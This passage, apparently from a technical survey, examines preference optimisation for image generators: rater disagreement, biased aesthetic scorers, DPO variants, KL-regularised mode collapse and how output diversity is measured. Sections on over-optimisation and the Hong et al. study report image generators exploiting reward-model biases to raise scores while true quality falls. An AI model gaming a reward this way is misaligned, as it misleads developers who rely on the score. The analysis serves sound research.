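Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on two art collections. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 177 scored at least 6.5, a threshold researchers often use for high quality. None of the 177 came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Many images from those departments show objects, which the predictor generally rates below flat pictures, so the result partly reflects the medium. The paintings in WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art, make a fairer comparison. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes account for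 39% of that collection but 73% of the images that scored 6.5 or more. The predictor gave such scores to 208 of 214 works by the Paris street painter Édouard Cortès and to one of 762 by Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

Most of the training images were photographs that photographers had judged, which fits this pattern. That doesn't prove the raters caused it, because the predictor works from CLIP's representation of each image, and some of the bias could come from CLIP. Taylor and colleagues suggest describing the score as a measure of photorealism, which would at least warn people who use it to select training data. Automatic aesthetic scores also shape preference datasets. For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to choose the top 10% of photographs in each category.

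### Judgements of harm

Outvoting a minority can have more serious consequences when raters are judging whether an image is harmful. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people rated 1,000 images for harm on a five-point scale. The raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. The images came from a public challenge to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. The researchers preferred images on which raters trained in safety policy had disagreed, so DIVE contains more disagreement than an ordinary sample would. Each image was shown with its prompt and rated by people from 20 to 30 of the groups.

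The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, but only 0.503 for the youngest age band compared with the oldest. The probabilities for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53 when people judged how harmful others would find the image. Overall agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A person's group therefore only weakly predicts any one answer.

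These modest differences can still change whether an image is judged safe. Rastogi and colleagues simulated small review panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then averaging each set. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of other raters would have passed as safe. A company that draws five raters at random from the whole pool would miss many of these images without knowing it.

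Pairwise labels make this worse because each label counts the same, however strongly the person feels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two outputs, A and B. For 90% of people, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 1. The other 10% also value A at 0.5, but they find B offensive and value it at −10. On average, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth −0.1, so A is better. But people in the majority choose B about 62% of the time, so B gets 56% of all labels and DPO favours it.

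The example assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's, which is hard to establish. DIVE's five-point scale at least lets people report a strong objection.

### Giving minority labels less weight

Some researchers treat minority labels mainly as a problem for training. *When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) separates plain errors from unusual but valid tastes. In one Pick-a-Pic pair, the image labeled as preferred is clearly worse in both quality and match with the prompt. For another pair, which shows a girl who used to be a cat, the researchers asked 25 people to choose; 18 chose the image that had lost, but seven agreed with the original label. The paper's method, Adaptive-DPO, reduces the influence of both kinds of label.

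Adaptive-DPO needs no extra raters. During training, it compares the current model with running averages of its earlier versions. For each pair, it calculates c, which is 1 minus the average probability that these versions give to the labelled winner, and s, the variance of their implied score differences. The pair's weight in the loss is then

weight = 1 / (1 + k · c · s)

with k = 10 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adaptive-DPO also asks the model to separate the two images by a wider margin when c · s is small, but the weight accounts for most of the improvement. Some invented values show how it behaves:

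| How the versions treat the label | c | s | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree with it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| They waver and mostly contradict it | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| They firmly contradict it | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.92 |

The last row shows a weakness of multiplying the two quantities. If every version rejects a label with equal confidence, the variance is close to zero and the label keeps almost its full weight, even though it may well be wrong.

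The argument for Adaptive-DPO is that labeling errors are common and do a lot of harm. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary DPO raised the ImageReward score from −0.15 to 0.16. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels removed about half of that gain, lowering the score to 0.00. Adaptive-DPO reached 0.34 with the same flipped labels and 0.43 with the original ones. It also did better than relabeling each pair by a majority vote of four automatic scorers and the original human label, which reached 0.32.

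Unlike a random flip, though, a real minority label may be an honest preference rather than an error. Pick-a-Pic generally has one judgement per pair, so Adaptive-DPO can identify labels that don't fit the general pattern but can't separate errors from honest disagreement. If it gave the matte labels in the fox example a weight of 0.18 and the glossy ones 0.91, the preference for glossy would rise from 60% to 88%. The evaluation wouldn't reveal this distortion, because Zhang and colleagues measured success with automatic scorers, including ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor, which themselves reflect pooled ratings.

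### Modelling the disagreement

A team can also keep the disagreement and train on it, most simply by using vote shares, known as soft labels. But in the fox example, this produces the same gap of 0.41 and a score that can't show who disagrees.

To represent separate groups, the reward model must give each image several scores. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of DPO that infer hidden types of people and optimise a separate model for each type. These extensions use expectation–maximisation, which starts with rough scores for each group and estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each group. It then refits each group's scores, giving more weight to raters who probably belong to that group, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

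Suppose 60% of raters belong to the glossy group and 40% to the matte group, and members follow their group's taste 70% of the time. A rater who picks glossy in four out of five comparisons has a 95% chance of belonging to the glossy group. After a single glossy choice, the chance is only 78%. The method therefore needs several answers from each rater and a record of which answers came from the same person.

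When rankings are pooled, the order of two images can depend on a third image that nobody likes best. Separate scores also solve this problem. In another example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, half of the population values output A at 6 and output B at 1, and the other half values them at 3 and 9. In a direct comparison, B wins narrowly, with 50.2% of the votes. A third output, C, is valued at 2 by everyone. A beats C 86% of the time, but B beats it only 63% of the time, because half the population likes C slightly better than B. If people compare all three pairs equally often, a single score puts A above B, even though everyone still values A and B the same as before. In an image dataset, the choice of generators to include could similarly change which of two closely matched styles scores higher.

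The best argument for keeping groups separate is that a team can merge their scores later, but can't split a merged score without the original answers. However, the algorithm will return as many groups as the team asks for, even if the disagreement is only noise. Repeating questions can guard against this. The generator also has to know which group a user belongs to, which leads towards reward models for individual people.

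### Choosing one taste

A third approach is to pick one artistic direction and tune towards it. Krea did this with FLUX.1 Krea, which it released in 2025 with Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX models. Krea argued that tuning on everyone's preferences at once produces an average that satisfies nobody. If one person loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a separate model could excel at each style, but a model tuned on both people's choices would commit to neither. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on the release, lists the symptoms of this averaging as simple symmetric compositions and softened textures. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, fewer than a million carefully selected images worked better than larger sets of mixed quality.

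Krea limited the argument to questions of taste. For legible text, correct anatomy and following the prompt, there is a right answer, and more data from more people helps because their mistakes tend to cancel out.

Pooled votes don't always lead to a compromise. In the 60/40 example, glossy pictures win outright, even against something in between. But suppose 45% of people like glossy best, 40% like matte best, and 15% like an in-between finish best, which everyone else ranks second. The in-between finish then beats glossy 55 to 45 and matte 60 to 40, although 85% of people would rather have something else. Bland results are therefore most likely when no taste has a majority and most people find the middle acceptable.

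Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and reports that it beat earlier open models in tests of human preference, but gives no figures. If the result is right, a deliberately chosen style can also win a general vote, which seems to conflict with the idea that general votes favour blandness. One explanation is that people like distinctive pictures, but the public preference datasets contained too few of them.

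LAION's predictor, which also depended on one person's taste, shows the danger of this approach because researchers went on to use it as a general measure of quality. Choosing a style openly avoids some of that harm, but only if users who dislike it can switch to models with different styles. Krea's own aims have since broadened, and Lee and colleagues present Krea 2 as a family of models for "wide aesthetic diversity and user creative control".

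### Do designers form factions?

Separate scores and separate models are worth the trouble only if people fall into groups. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) looked for such groups among professional graphic designers and found no sign of them. Ten designers, in two panels of five, judged posters, logos and other designs from four recent image models. They used nine criteria, such as colour harmony, typography and overall preference, with 80 prompts for each. For every prompt, each designer compared all six pairs of images, and the researchers turned those comparisons into a ranking.

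The designers agreed only moderately. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance-level agreement, average agreement between two designers ranged from 0.10 for colour harmony to 0.22 for rendering the requested text correctly. On the same scale, agreement was 0.14 for people ranking sushi, 0.22 for films and 0.30 for images from the four strongest generators in HPDv2's test set. Almost half of the designers' comparisons ended in a 3–2 vote.

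Zhu and colleagues counted majority cycles to test whether factions caused this. A cycle occurs when most of the panel prefers A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. They expected factions to produce more cycles than random rankings, and a weak shared taste with noise to produce fewer. Random rankings produce a cycle for 21% of prompts. The designers' rates ranged from 6% to 15%, and four of the nine rates were low enough to rule out chance. The paper concludes that a single score trained on soft labels is a sensible baseline and that there are no distinct groups for a multi-group model to capture.

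The cycle test can't support all of that conclusion. If three designers share one ranking and the other two share the opposite one, the majority always follows the three, so there are no cycles. Cycles need at least three different rankings, so two opposing camps would also produce a low rate.

Average agreement is more useful evidence, because two camps with opposite rankings would average −0.2, well below the observed values. But camps can differ without being opposites. If designers agreed at 0.4 within each camp and only at chance level across camps, the average would be 0.16, close to the observed figure for overall preference. Measuring agreement separately for every pair of designers would check for this, since two camps would show up as two clusters of designers who agree with each other.

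Five raters are also very few people. The same five judged every prompt within a panel, so 80 prompts give a detailed picture of those designers but don't add any new ones. The chance that a minority taste appears at all in a random panel of five is limited:

| Share of designers with the taste | Nobody on the panel | One person | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 20% | 33% | 41% | 26% |
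| 40% | 8% | 26% | 66% |

When a panel includes only one person from a group with shared preferences, that person looks eccentric. Each TASTE panel had one designer who stood out. In one panel, this designer was part of the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria, and in the other, on three of four. Zhu and colleagues regard these two designers as low-agreement raters who might receive less weight in training, but each could equally be the only panel member from a larger group.

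The modelling results don't settle the question either. Soft labels did no better than ordinary ones in the team's tests, and the team didn't report training a model with several groups. A single score with soft labels is still a reasonable starting point, because it is simple and nothing in the data shows that it fails for these ten people.

A single score for everyone is harder to defend. Existing reward models predicted the designers' majority choices little better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2, matched those choices 54.3% of the time, PickScore 52.2% and LAION's aesthetic predictor 49.9%. A small model trained on the designers' own choices reached 61.1%. Part of the difference must come from the subject, since the older models learned mostly from pictures without typography or layout. But designers' preferences may also differ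 from those of the web users and annotators whose choices trained the older models, and that disagreement wouldn't show up in a panel of only designers.

A larger panel would show much more clearly whether designers split into factions. If 20% of the profession shared a taste, a panel of 50 designers would include at least five people with that taste 98% of the time, enough to see whether they agree with one another. Each designer on the panel would need to judge only some of the prompts, as long as different designers' sets of prompts overlapped.

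## Why preference optimisation narrows the output

Even if a larger panel settled every disagreement and a reward model reproduced its average scores exactly, a generator tuned on those scores could lose most of its variety, because a narrow output often maximises the usual training objective. Errors in a real reward model narrow the output further and push it towards a particular look. DPO can also, for a separate reason, make the generator less likely to produce even the images that raters preferred.

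### The distribution that training aims for

For a single prompt, the objective for the tuned model π is still the average score minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = E{r(x)} − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive the distribution that maximises J. It multiplies each image's probability under the reference model by an exponential of its score:

π*(x) = π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

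Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β · log(π*(x)/π_ref(x)) + β · log Z. Putting this in place of r(x) in the objective leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to study the distribution that maximises J, separately from how closely any algorithm approaches it.

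Suppose a prompt leaves the style open and the reference model produces four styles equally often. The formula gives these shares:

| Style | Score | Before tuning | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit photograph | 1.0 | 25% | 34.8% | 56.4% | 87.5% |
| Oil painting | 0.8 | 25% | 28.5% | 29.0% | 11.8% |
| Charcoal sketch | 0.5 | 25% | 21.1% | 10.7% | 0.6% |
| Flat poster | 0.2 | 25% | 15.6% | 3.9% | 0.03% |

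At β = 0.1 the average score rises from 0.63 to 0.97, so training has done what the objective specifies. But the model now makes a flat poster about once in 3,400 images, and a user who asks for four images gets four sunlit photographs 59% of the time.

The shares change so much because the ratio between two styles depends on exp(score difference / β). If these are Bradley–Terry scores, the 0.2 gap between the photograph and the oil painting means that 55% of raters would choose the photograph. At β = 1, the tuned model produces the two styles in the same 55/45 proportion. At β = 0.1, the formula raises those odds to the tenth power, which makes photographs 7.4 times as common as oil paintings. The 60/40 split between glossy and matte pictures would become 98/2.

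The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. GRPO changes that scale when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05, a nominal β of 0.1 acts roughly like 0.005 on the original scores. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues' project page gives as an example of a low setting, a score advantage of 0.01 makes one image 22,000 times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single highest-scoring image, if there is one.

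When two styles score the same, the tuned model keeps the reference model's ratio between them at any β. If the reference model makes nine photographs for every sketch, so does the tuned model. At β = 0.1, the sketch would have to score 0.22 higher than the photograph to become as common.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, every option with a nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability under the optimum. Some theorists describe the penalty as a guarantee against collapse, but the remaining probability can be too small to be useful. The flat poster keeps only 0.03%, which is of little use to someone who wants a poster. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the KL term isn't a reliable fix, though many researchers expect it to preserve more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this version can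 also have a highly concentrated optimum.

### No credit for being different

Training without a KL penalty leads to the same place by another route. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, treat a model's output for one prompt as a mixture of K styles. If style k has share w_k and average score r_k, the expected score is the sum of w_k · r_k. As training raises this sum, each share changes at the rate

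dw_k/dt = w_k · (r_k − r_avg)

where r_avg is the current average over all the model's images. A style grows only while it scores above that average. In the four-style example, the average starts at 0.63, so the oil painting, at 0.8, gains ground at first and reaches a share of about 30%. By then, the growing number of photographs has pushed the average past 0.8, and the oil painting starts to disappear as well. A developer who checked early in training would see two healthy styles.

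The exact solution to this equation is that w_k(t) is proportional to w_k(0) · exp(r_k · t). This is the earlier formula with training time t in place of 1/β, so ten units of training without a penalty give the same shares as the optimum at β = 0.1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* similarly finds that the log ratio of two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly under idealised training. The paper concludes that the usual explanations for collapse, too little exploration and too weak a penalty, are incomplete, because the pressure towards collapse comes from maximising expected reward. Real generators won't follow these curves exactly, because all styles share the same network weights, so changing one affects the others.

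The reward score does not measure how much an image differs from the others in its group. Suppose a group has three nearly identical images of a sunlit fox that score 0.90 each, and a charcoal drawing of a fox that scores 0.85. The GRPO formula gives each sunlit fox an advantage of 0.58 and the charcoal fox −1.73. Training then makes the only image that offers the user a real choice less likely, because of a 0.05 gap that could easily be noise in the reward model. If the charcoal fox had also scored 0.90, all four advantages would be zero, so training would still not reward it for being different.

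*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in general terms. The expected reward is linear in the model's distribution, so a mixture of styles scores the average of its parts' scores. If two styles both score 1, a model that makes only one of them scores 1, and so does a model that makes them half and half. No score for single images can rank the mixture higher, so an objective that favours it needs a term that depends on the whole set of images.

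### Where the KL penalty is weak

A larger β would keep more variety, but *DiverseGRPO* leaves the penalty out of its baseline because the penalty slowed the improvement in quality so much. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study of language models, describes the same trade-off. The penalty preserves some of the model's original diversity, which would otherwise keep declining, but makes the model less accurate on the training tasks.

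The penalty is also poorly placed for protecting variety in images. Flow-GRPO and similar methods apply it to each denoising step, where it equals

‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖² / (2 · variance of the step's noise)

The two μ terms are the average next images that the tuned and reference models predict from the same noisy image. Early steps have the most noise, so the penalty for shifting the prediction by a given amount is smallest there. If one step has four times the noise variance of another, the same shift incurs a quarter of the penalty. But the early steps determine the layout. *DiverseGRPO* had images share part of their denoising path and found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. The usual penalty is therefore weakest in the steps that produce most of the variety, and strongest in the late steps, which mainly refine detail.

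Another weakness is that training measures the penalty only on images the current model makes. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* points out that once a style stops appearing in the samples, it stops contributing to the gradient. If flat posters make up 0.03% of the output, fewer than 1% of groups of 24 images will contain one. The penalty can still lower the probability of photographs that have become too common, but the samples almost never include a poster whose probability it could raise.

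In that paper's runs with PickScore, adding a KL penalty to GRPO recovered only about a tenth of the variety that GRPO had removed, by one measure. A larger penalty weight (β) would presumably have recovered more but lowered the reward. Passaro and colleagues add that a penalty on denoising steps can apply even when the model reaches exactly the same images by a different path, so part of its effect is unrelated to variety.

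### Biases that grow under optimisation

Everything so far applies to a perfectly accurate score. Real reward models also favour certain looks more than people do, and the exponential formula amplifies this bias in the same way as a real preference. Suppose people slightly prefer matte pictures, with true scores of 0.6 for matte and 0.5 for glossy, but the reward model adds 0.2 to anything glossy. Starting from equal shares, the optimum is:

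| Setting | Glossy share | Average score from the reward model | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50% | 0.650 | 0.550 |
| β = 1 | 52% | 0.652 | 0.548 |
| β = 0.1 | 73% | 0.673 | 0.527 |
| β = 0.02 | 99% | 0.699 | 0.501 |

The measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. This is over-optimisation, and the developer sees only the measured score. With milder biases, the true score often rises for a while before it falls, as in Ban and colleagues' runs with the Arena reward.

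The best-known bias of this kind is towards smooth, glossy rendering. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the prompt asked for a minimalist picture and the generated image was oily and over-rendered. A person rated the image low, but the reward model, HPSv2.1, gave it a high score. When the researchers added "realistic" to the reward model's prompt, the score for the same image fell closer to the person's rating. The drop shows that HPSv2.1 can tell glossy from realistic, but it doesn't prove that the original score was wrong. HPSv2.1 measures how closely an image's vector matches the prompt's vector, and a glossy picture is a worse match for a prompt that includes "realistic". The evidence of bias is the mismatch between the first score and the person's rating, which is a single example.

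Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found related biases when they trained the image generator Janus-Pro on HPS, the family of reward models that includes HPSv2. The HPS score and a separate aesthetic score rose, while measures of whether the pictures contained the right objects fell. The pictures became over-saturated and unrealistic, and the metrics collapsed soon after 1,200 training steps. Adding a reward from an object detector made training steadier, but the pictures stayed over-saturated. Hong and colleagues also collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible faults such as distorted objects. HPS scored the clean image higher in only 108 pairs, so training on HPS gives a generator little reward for avoiding such faults.

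How much a score's bias shows in the images depends on the generator. *Follow-Your-Preference*, which tunes models that fill in missing parts of images, found that HPSv2 favours bright light, vivid colour and intricate detail. Tuning on it made BrushNet's already vibrant images garish but improved FLUX.1 Fill's plain ones. A biased score can therefore correct a generator that has the opposite bias, at least until training overshoots.

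Newer reward models have reduced the problem but not ended it. Ma and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four reward models in turn and saw much less reward hacking with HPSv3, their own model, than with the older ones. Yet *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows HPSv3 scoring a colour image above a black-and-white one when the prompt asked for black-and-white film. Ban and colleagues saw their generator drift towards photorealism even when prompts asked for a cartoon.

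### Biases that begin with the raters

Some of these biases come from people. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) asked 47 participants to rank faces that they believed were all AI-generated. Half were real photographs, which should differ little in fidelity. Even among those, participants tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference, but it persisted when they asked for fidelity or quality. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so placing a face high may have led some of them to rate it as more attractive.

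Mannering and colleagues then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and scored the results. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3. It came fourth for ImageReward, whose annotation instructions put less weight on personal taste. Generation guided by such preferences made faces younger and more feminine, and sometimes overrode prompts that asked for an unattractive face. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports a similar narrowing by race. Optimising images for HPS or ImageReward scores made pictures of diverse people converge on White people.

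### Both likelihoods can fall under DPO

In theory, DPO has the same target distribution π* as the methods that use a reward model, so it creates the same pressure towards high-scoring styles. In practice, it can also have a problem of its own. Lee and colleagues at Krea found, with several mixtures of preference data, that DPO made both images in a pair less likely. The gap between them still widened because the rejected image's likelihood fell faster.

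As the earlier example with denoising errors showed, the DPO loss can improve even when the winner becomes less likely. Imagine that the model can make only a limited number of distinct images and gives the winner and the loser a probability of 2% each. If training lowers the winner to 1% and the loser to 0.1%, the loss improves because the winner is now ten times as likely as the loser. But the pair's combined probability has fallen from 4% to 1.1%. The other 2.9 percentage points must go to other images, which the rater never saw, and the loss for this pair does nothing to ensure that those images are good.

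Lee and colleagues note that this would be harmless if both images were worse than what the model already makes, since the model should then move away from both. Often, though, at least one is better. In Krea's runs, the model drifted from its pre-training distribution, and fine-grained artefacts appeared late in training. This drift differs from the narrowing in the four-style example because the displaced probability can spread over many bad images.

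*Diffusion-SDPO* found the same pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using denoising error in place of likelihood, and explains it through the gradients. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the winner's and the loser's errors with respect to the model's weights. A small training step of size η moves the weights against g_w and along g_l, which changes the winner's error by about

−η · (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

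The winner's error rises whenever g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². For example, if g_w has length 1, g_l has length 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, then g_w · g_l is 1.5 while ‖g_w‖² is only 1, so the winner gets worse. Two pictures of the same fox are likely to have overlapping gradients, since both depend on much of the same knowledge in the network. Training also tends to make the imbalance worse, because the gradient of a squared error grows with the error, as *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) explains. As the loser's error rises and the winner's falls, the push on the loser strengthens and the pull on the winner weakens.

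Language models show the same effect. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers towards zero.

Having only one judgement per pair adds to the problem, because the DPO loss then keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows, and no finite gap minimises it. If ten people judged the pair and seven chose the winner, the loss with a target of 0.7 would be lowest at a finite gap. That would remove one reason for the model to keep widening the gap, but the likelihoods of both images could still fall together.

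### Which causes better labels would remove

A developer with a large budget for human feedback could fix some of these causes and leave others untouched:

| Cause | What more or better labels would do |
|---|---|
| The reward model misjudges kinds of images that raters seldom compared | Largely remove it, if raters judge images from the model in training |
| The training data leave out contested pairs, which exaggerates score gaps | Remove it, if the team keeps those pairs and their vote shares |
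| Raters respond to features the question didn't ask about, such as attractive faces | Reduce it with a better question, but preserve it with more answers to the old one |
| DPO lowers the likelihood of both images | Reduce the damage, but leave the loss that permits it |
| Probability grows exponentially with the score | Nothing |
| The score rates each image separately | Nothing, as long as raters also judge images separately |
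| The KL penalty is weak in early steps and for styles the model has stopped making | Nothing |

Better labels should do more for across-prompt range than for within-prompt diversity. When a prompt asks for a charcoal sketch, an accurate reward model gives charcoal the highest score, so optimisation favours the sketch. If the reward model scores a photorealistic image above a cartoon when the prompt asks for a cartoon, suitable comparisons can correct the error. Some leakage would remain because all prompts share the same network, and a tendency learned on "a fox in the snow" can carry over to other requests. When the prompt leaves the style open, though, the sunlit photograph may score highest because people do like it slightly better, in which case more accurate labels would not help the other three styles.

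Cleaner labels can even make the output for such a prompt narrower. Suppose people prefer glossy to matte by 60 to 40, but a fifth of the raters answer at random. The observed split is then 58 to 42, and at β = 0.1 the optimum contains 3.8% matte pictures. If the team screens out these raters and keeps β the same, the reward model learns the true split, and the matte share falls to 1.7%.

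## How lost variety is measured and what the measurements show

Researchers measure a real generator's variety by sampling images and estimating how much they differ. They can't simply calculate a change, such as a fall in matte pictures from 3.8% to 1.7% of the output, because they have no formula that lists every style and its share. Their estimate depends on which images they compare and what they count as a difference.

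### Distances and effective kinds

Most automatic measures of variety first pass each image through a neural network trained for another purpose. The network turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and similar images have similar features. The simplest measure is the average distance d between features across all pairs of images in the set.

*It's Never Too Late* uses three common versions of d. LPIPS adds up the differences at five depths of VGG16, an older image classifier, so it is very sensitive to texture, colour and position. The DINO distance uses DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, and reflects more of what a picture shows. DreamSim is trained to match people's sense of similarity. All three are near 0 for similar images and closer to 1 for very different ones.

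*The Vendi Score* (2022) estimates an effective number of kinds instead. Ecologists often define the diversity of a habitat as the exponential of the entropy of its species' shares p_k:

effective number of kinds = exp(−Σ p_k · log p_k)

Four equally common species give 4, and a habitat made up almost entirely of one species gives a number just above 1. Images don't come sorted into species, so the Vendi Score starts from a matrix K of the similarities between every pair of n images. The eigenvalues of K/n, which add up to 1, replace the species' shares. If similarity is 1 between images of the same kind and 0 between images of different kinds, the nonzero eigenvalues are exactly each kind's share of the images.

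In the earlier example with four styles, treating the styles as fully distinct gives these values:

| Setting | Effective number of kinds | Average pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| β = 1 | 3.8 | 0.73 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.22 |

Both measures fall here, but they can disagree about small sets. Three identical pictures and one that has nothing in common with them have an average distance of 0.5, the same as four pictures that are all half alike. The Vendi Score is 1.8 for the first set and 2.9 for the second, which better matches the number of real choices a user has. *It's Never Too Late* gives this as the main advantage of measures that treat the set as a whole, and says that making one image very different can't raise them. That claim is slightly too strong, since replacing one of four identical pictures with a completely different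 one raises the average distance halfway to its maximum and the Vendi Score a quarter of the way.

Small sets also understate a model's variety. A generator that makes four distinct styles equally often has a true score of 4, but sets of four images average 2.6 because some styles repeat and others don't appear. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with another model's score at the same set size. Detecting rare styles takes far larger samples. At β = 0.1, charcoal sketches make up 0.6% of the output, so a sample of 100 images has only a 45% chance of including any.

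*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 21 feature-based measures respond to the number of categories in a dataset, how evenly the items are spread over them, and how different the categories are. Several measures beat average pairwise distance, the most popular one, on all three tests. The best overall was Graph Entropy, which first links the items into a network. The tests used simulated points and Wikipedia text in sets of 10,000, so the ranking may not hold for sets of four images. Separating the three properties is still useful for preference optimisation. In the four-style example, tuning keeps all four styles and the differences between them, but spreads the images much less evenly across the styles.

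### Variety that is only error

All these measures can rise because images have become worse in different ways, for example when one fox has four legs and another has five. *It's Never Too Late* demonstrates the problem by adjusting the starting noise to maximise one measure at a time. Maximising DreamSim sometimes blurred an image, since losing fine detail increases the distance. Maximising a measure based on colour histograms tended to produce plain backgrounds in different solid colours. LPIPS could rise while a surfboard specified in the prompt was still missing. Starting from noise with stronger low frequencies also raised the diversity scores, but high settings produced patchy artefacts.

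Researchers usually guard against this by also reporting a quality score. Because an average over the set can hide one ruined image, *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) reports the reward of the worst image in each set alongside the average DreamSim distance. This catches some failures, but a reward model also favors some styles over others. If it gives low scores to flat posters, a set containing one good flat poster looks as bad as a set containing one failed photograph. Telling the two apart requires a separate check for faults or a person to look at the images.

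### Asking people about sets

People can judge variety well if they know what kind of variety to look for. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) first tested raters on comparisons between image sets where the correct answer was known. Some sets varied only an attribute of the object, such as its colour, some varied only the object, and some varied both. Only variety in the attribute counted, so the correct answer was sometimes that the two sets were equally diverse.

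| Question | Correct, sets of four | Correct, sets of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which set is more diverse in the named attribute? | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| The same, after counting the attribute's values in each set | – | 77.9% |

The researchers describe the results in the first row as chance level. Without a named attribute, each rater has to decide what the question is about. A red apple, a red car and a red bird are a varied set by any ordinary standard, and a rater who said so was wrong only because the researchers had colour in mind. The results therefore don't show that people can't see variety.

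The main study compared five generators on 86 pairs of an object and an attribute, such as the species of a tree or the material of a coffee cup. Raters saw two sets of eight images, counted how many different values of the attribute appeared in each, and chose the more diverse set. Five raters judged each comparison. Their agreement was above 0.8, where 1 is perfect, which is far higher than usual for questions of taste. Each comparison took 32 seconds on average, about three times the ten seconds assumed earlier for a preference judgement.

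Albuquerque and colleagues checked the Vendi Score against these answers. It matched the raters' choice in about 65% of all comparisons, and in about 80% of the quarter where the raters' counts differed by more than four. The score can therefore detect a severe collapse but does not reliably show which of two similar models is more varied. The choice of feature network made little difference over the full set of comparisons, and specifying the relevant attribute to the network did not significantly improve accuracy.

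Other recent studies have used looser questions, smaller samples or both. *It's Never Too Late* asked people which grid of four images had more variety. They chose the grids with optimised noise over ordinary ones 85% to 90% of the time, so a vague question can be enough when the difference is large. In *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025), 32 people chose between outputs on a single criterion, "Diversity & Creativity". The paper's method won 84% and 78% of the votes against two rivals, but a set of striking images could win such a vote without being more varied.

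*Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) tested a narrower question and got a clearer result. 25 people looked at 22 pairs of group pictures and chose the picture in each pair whose faces were less alike. The average similarity between face features had a correlation of 0.91 with their choices. However, each pair had one picture from the paper's own method and one from FLUX, and the more and less varied pictures formed two separate clusters, so they were easier to tell apart than pictures from two similar models would be.

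### What DivGenBench found

DivGenBench, from December 2025, is a benchmark for the narrowing that preference optimisation causes. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* introduced it with 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the prompts request | How the benchmark scores the images |
|---|---|---|
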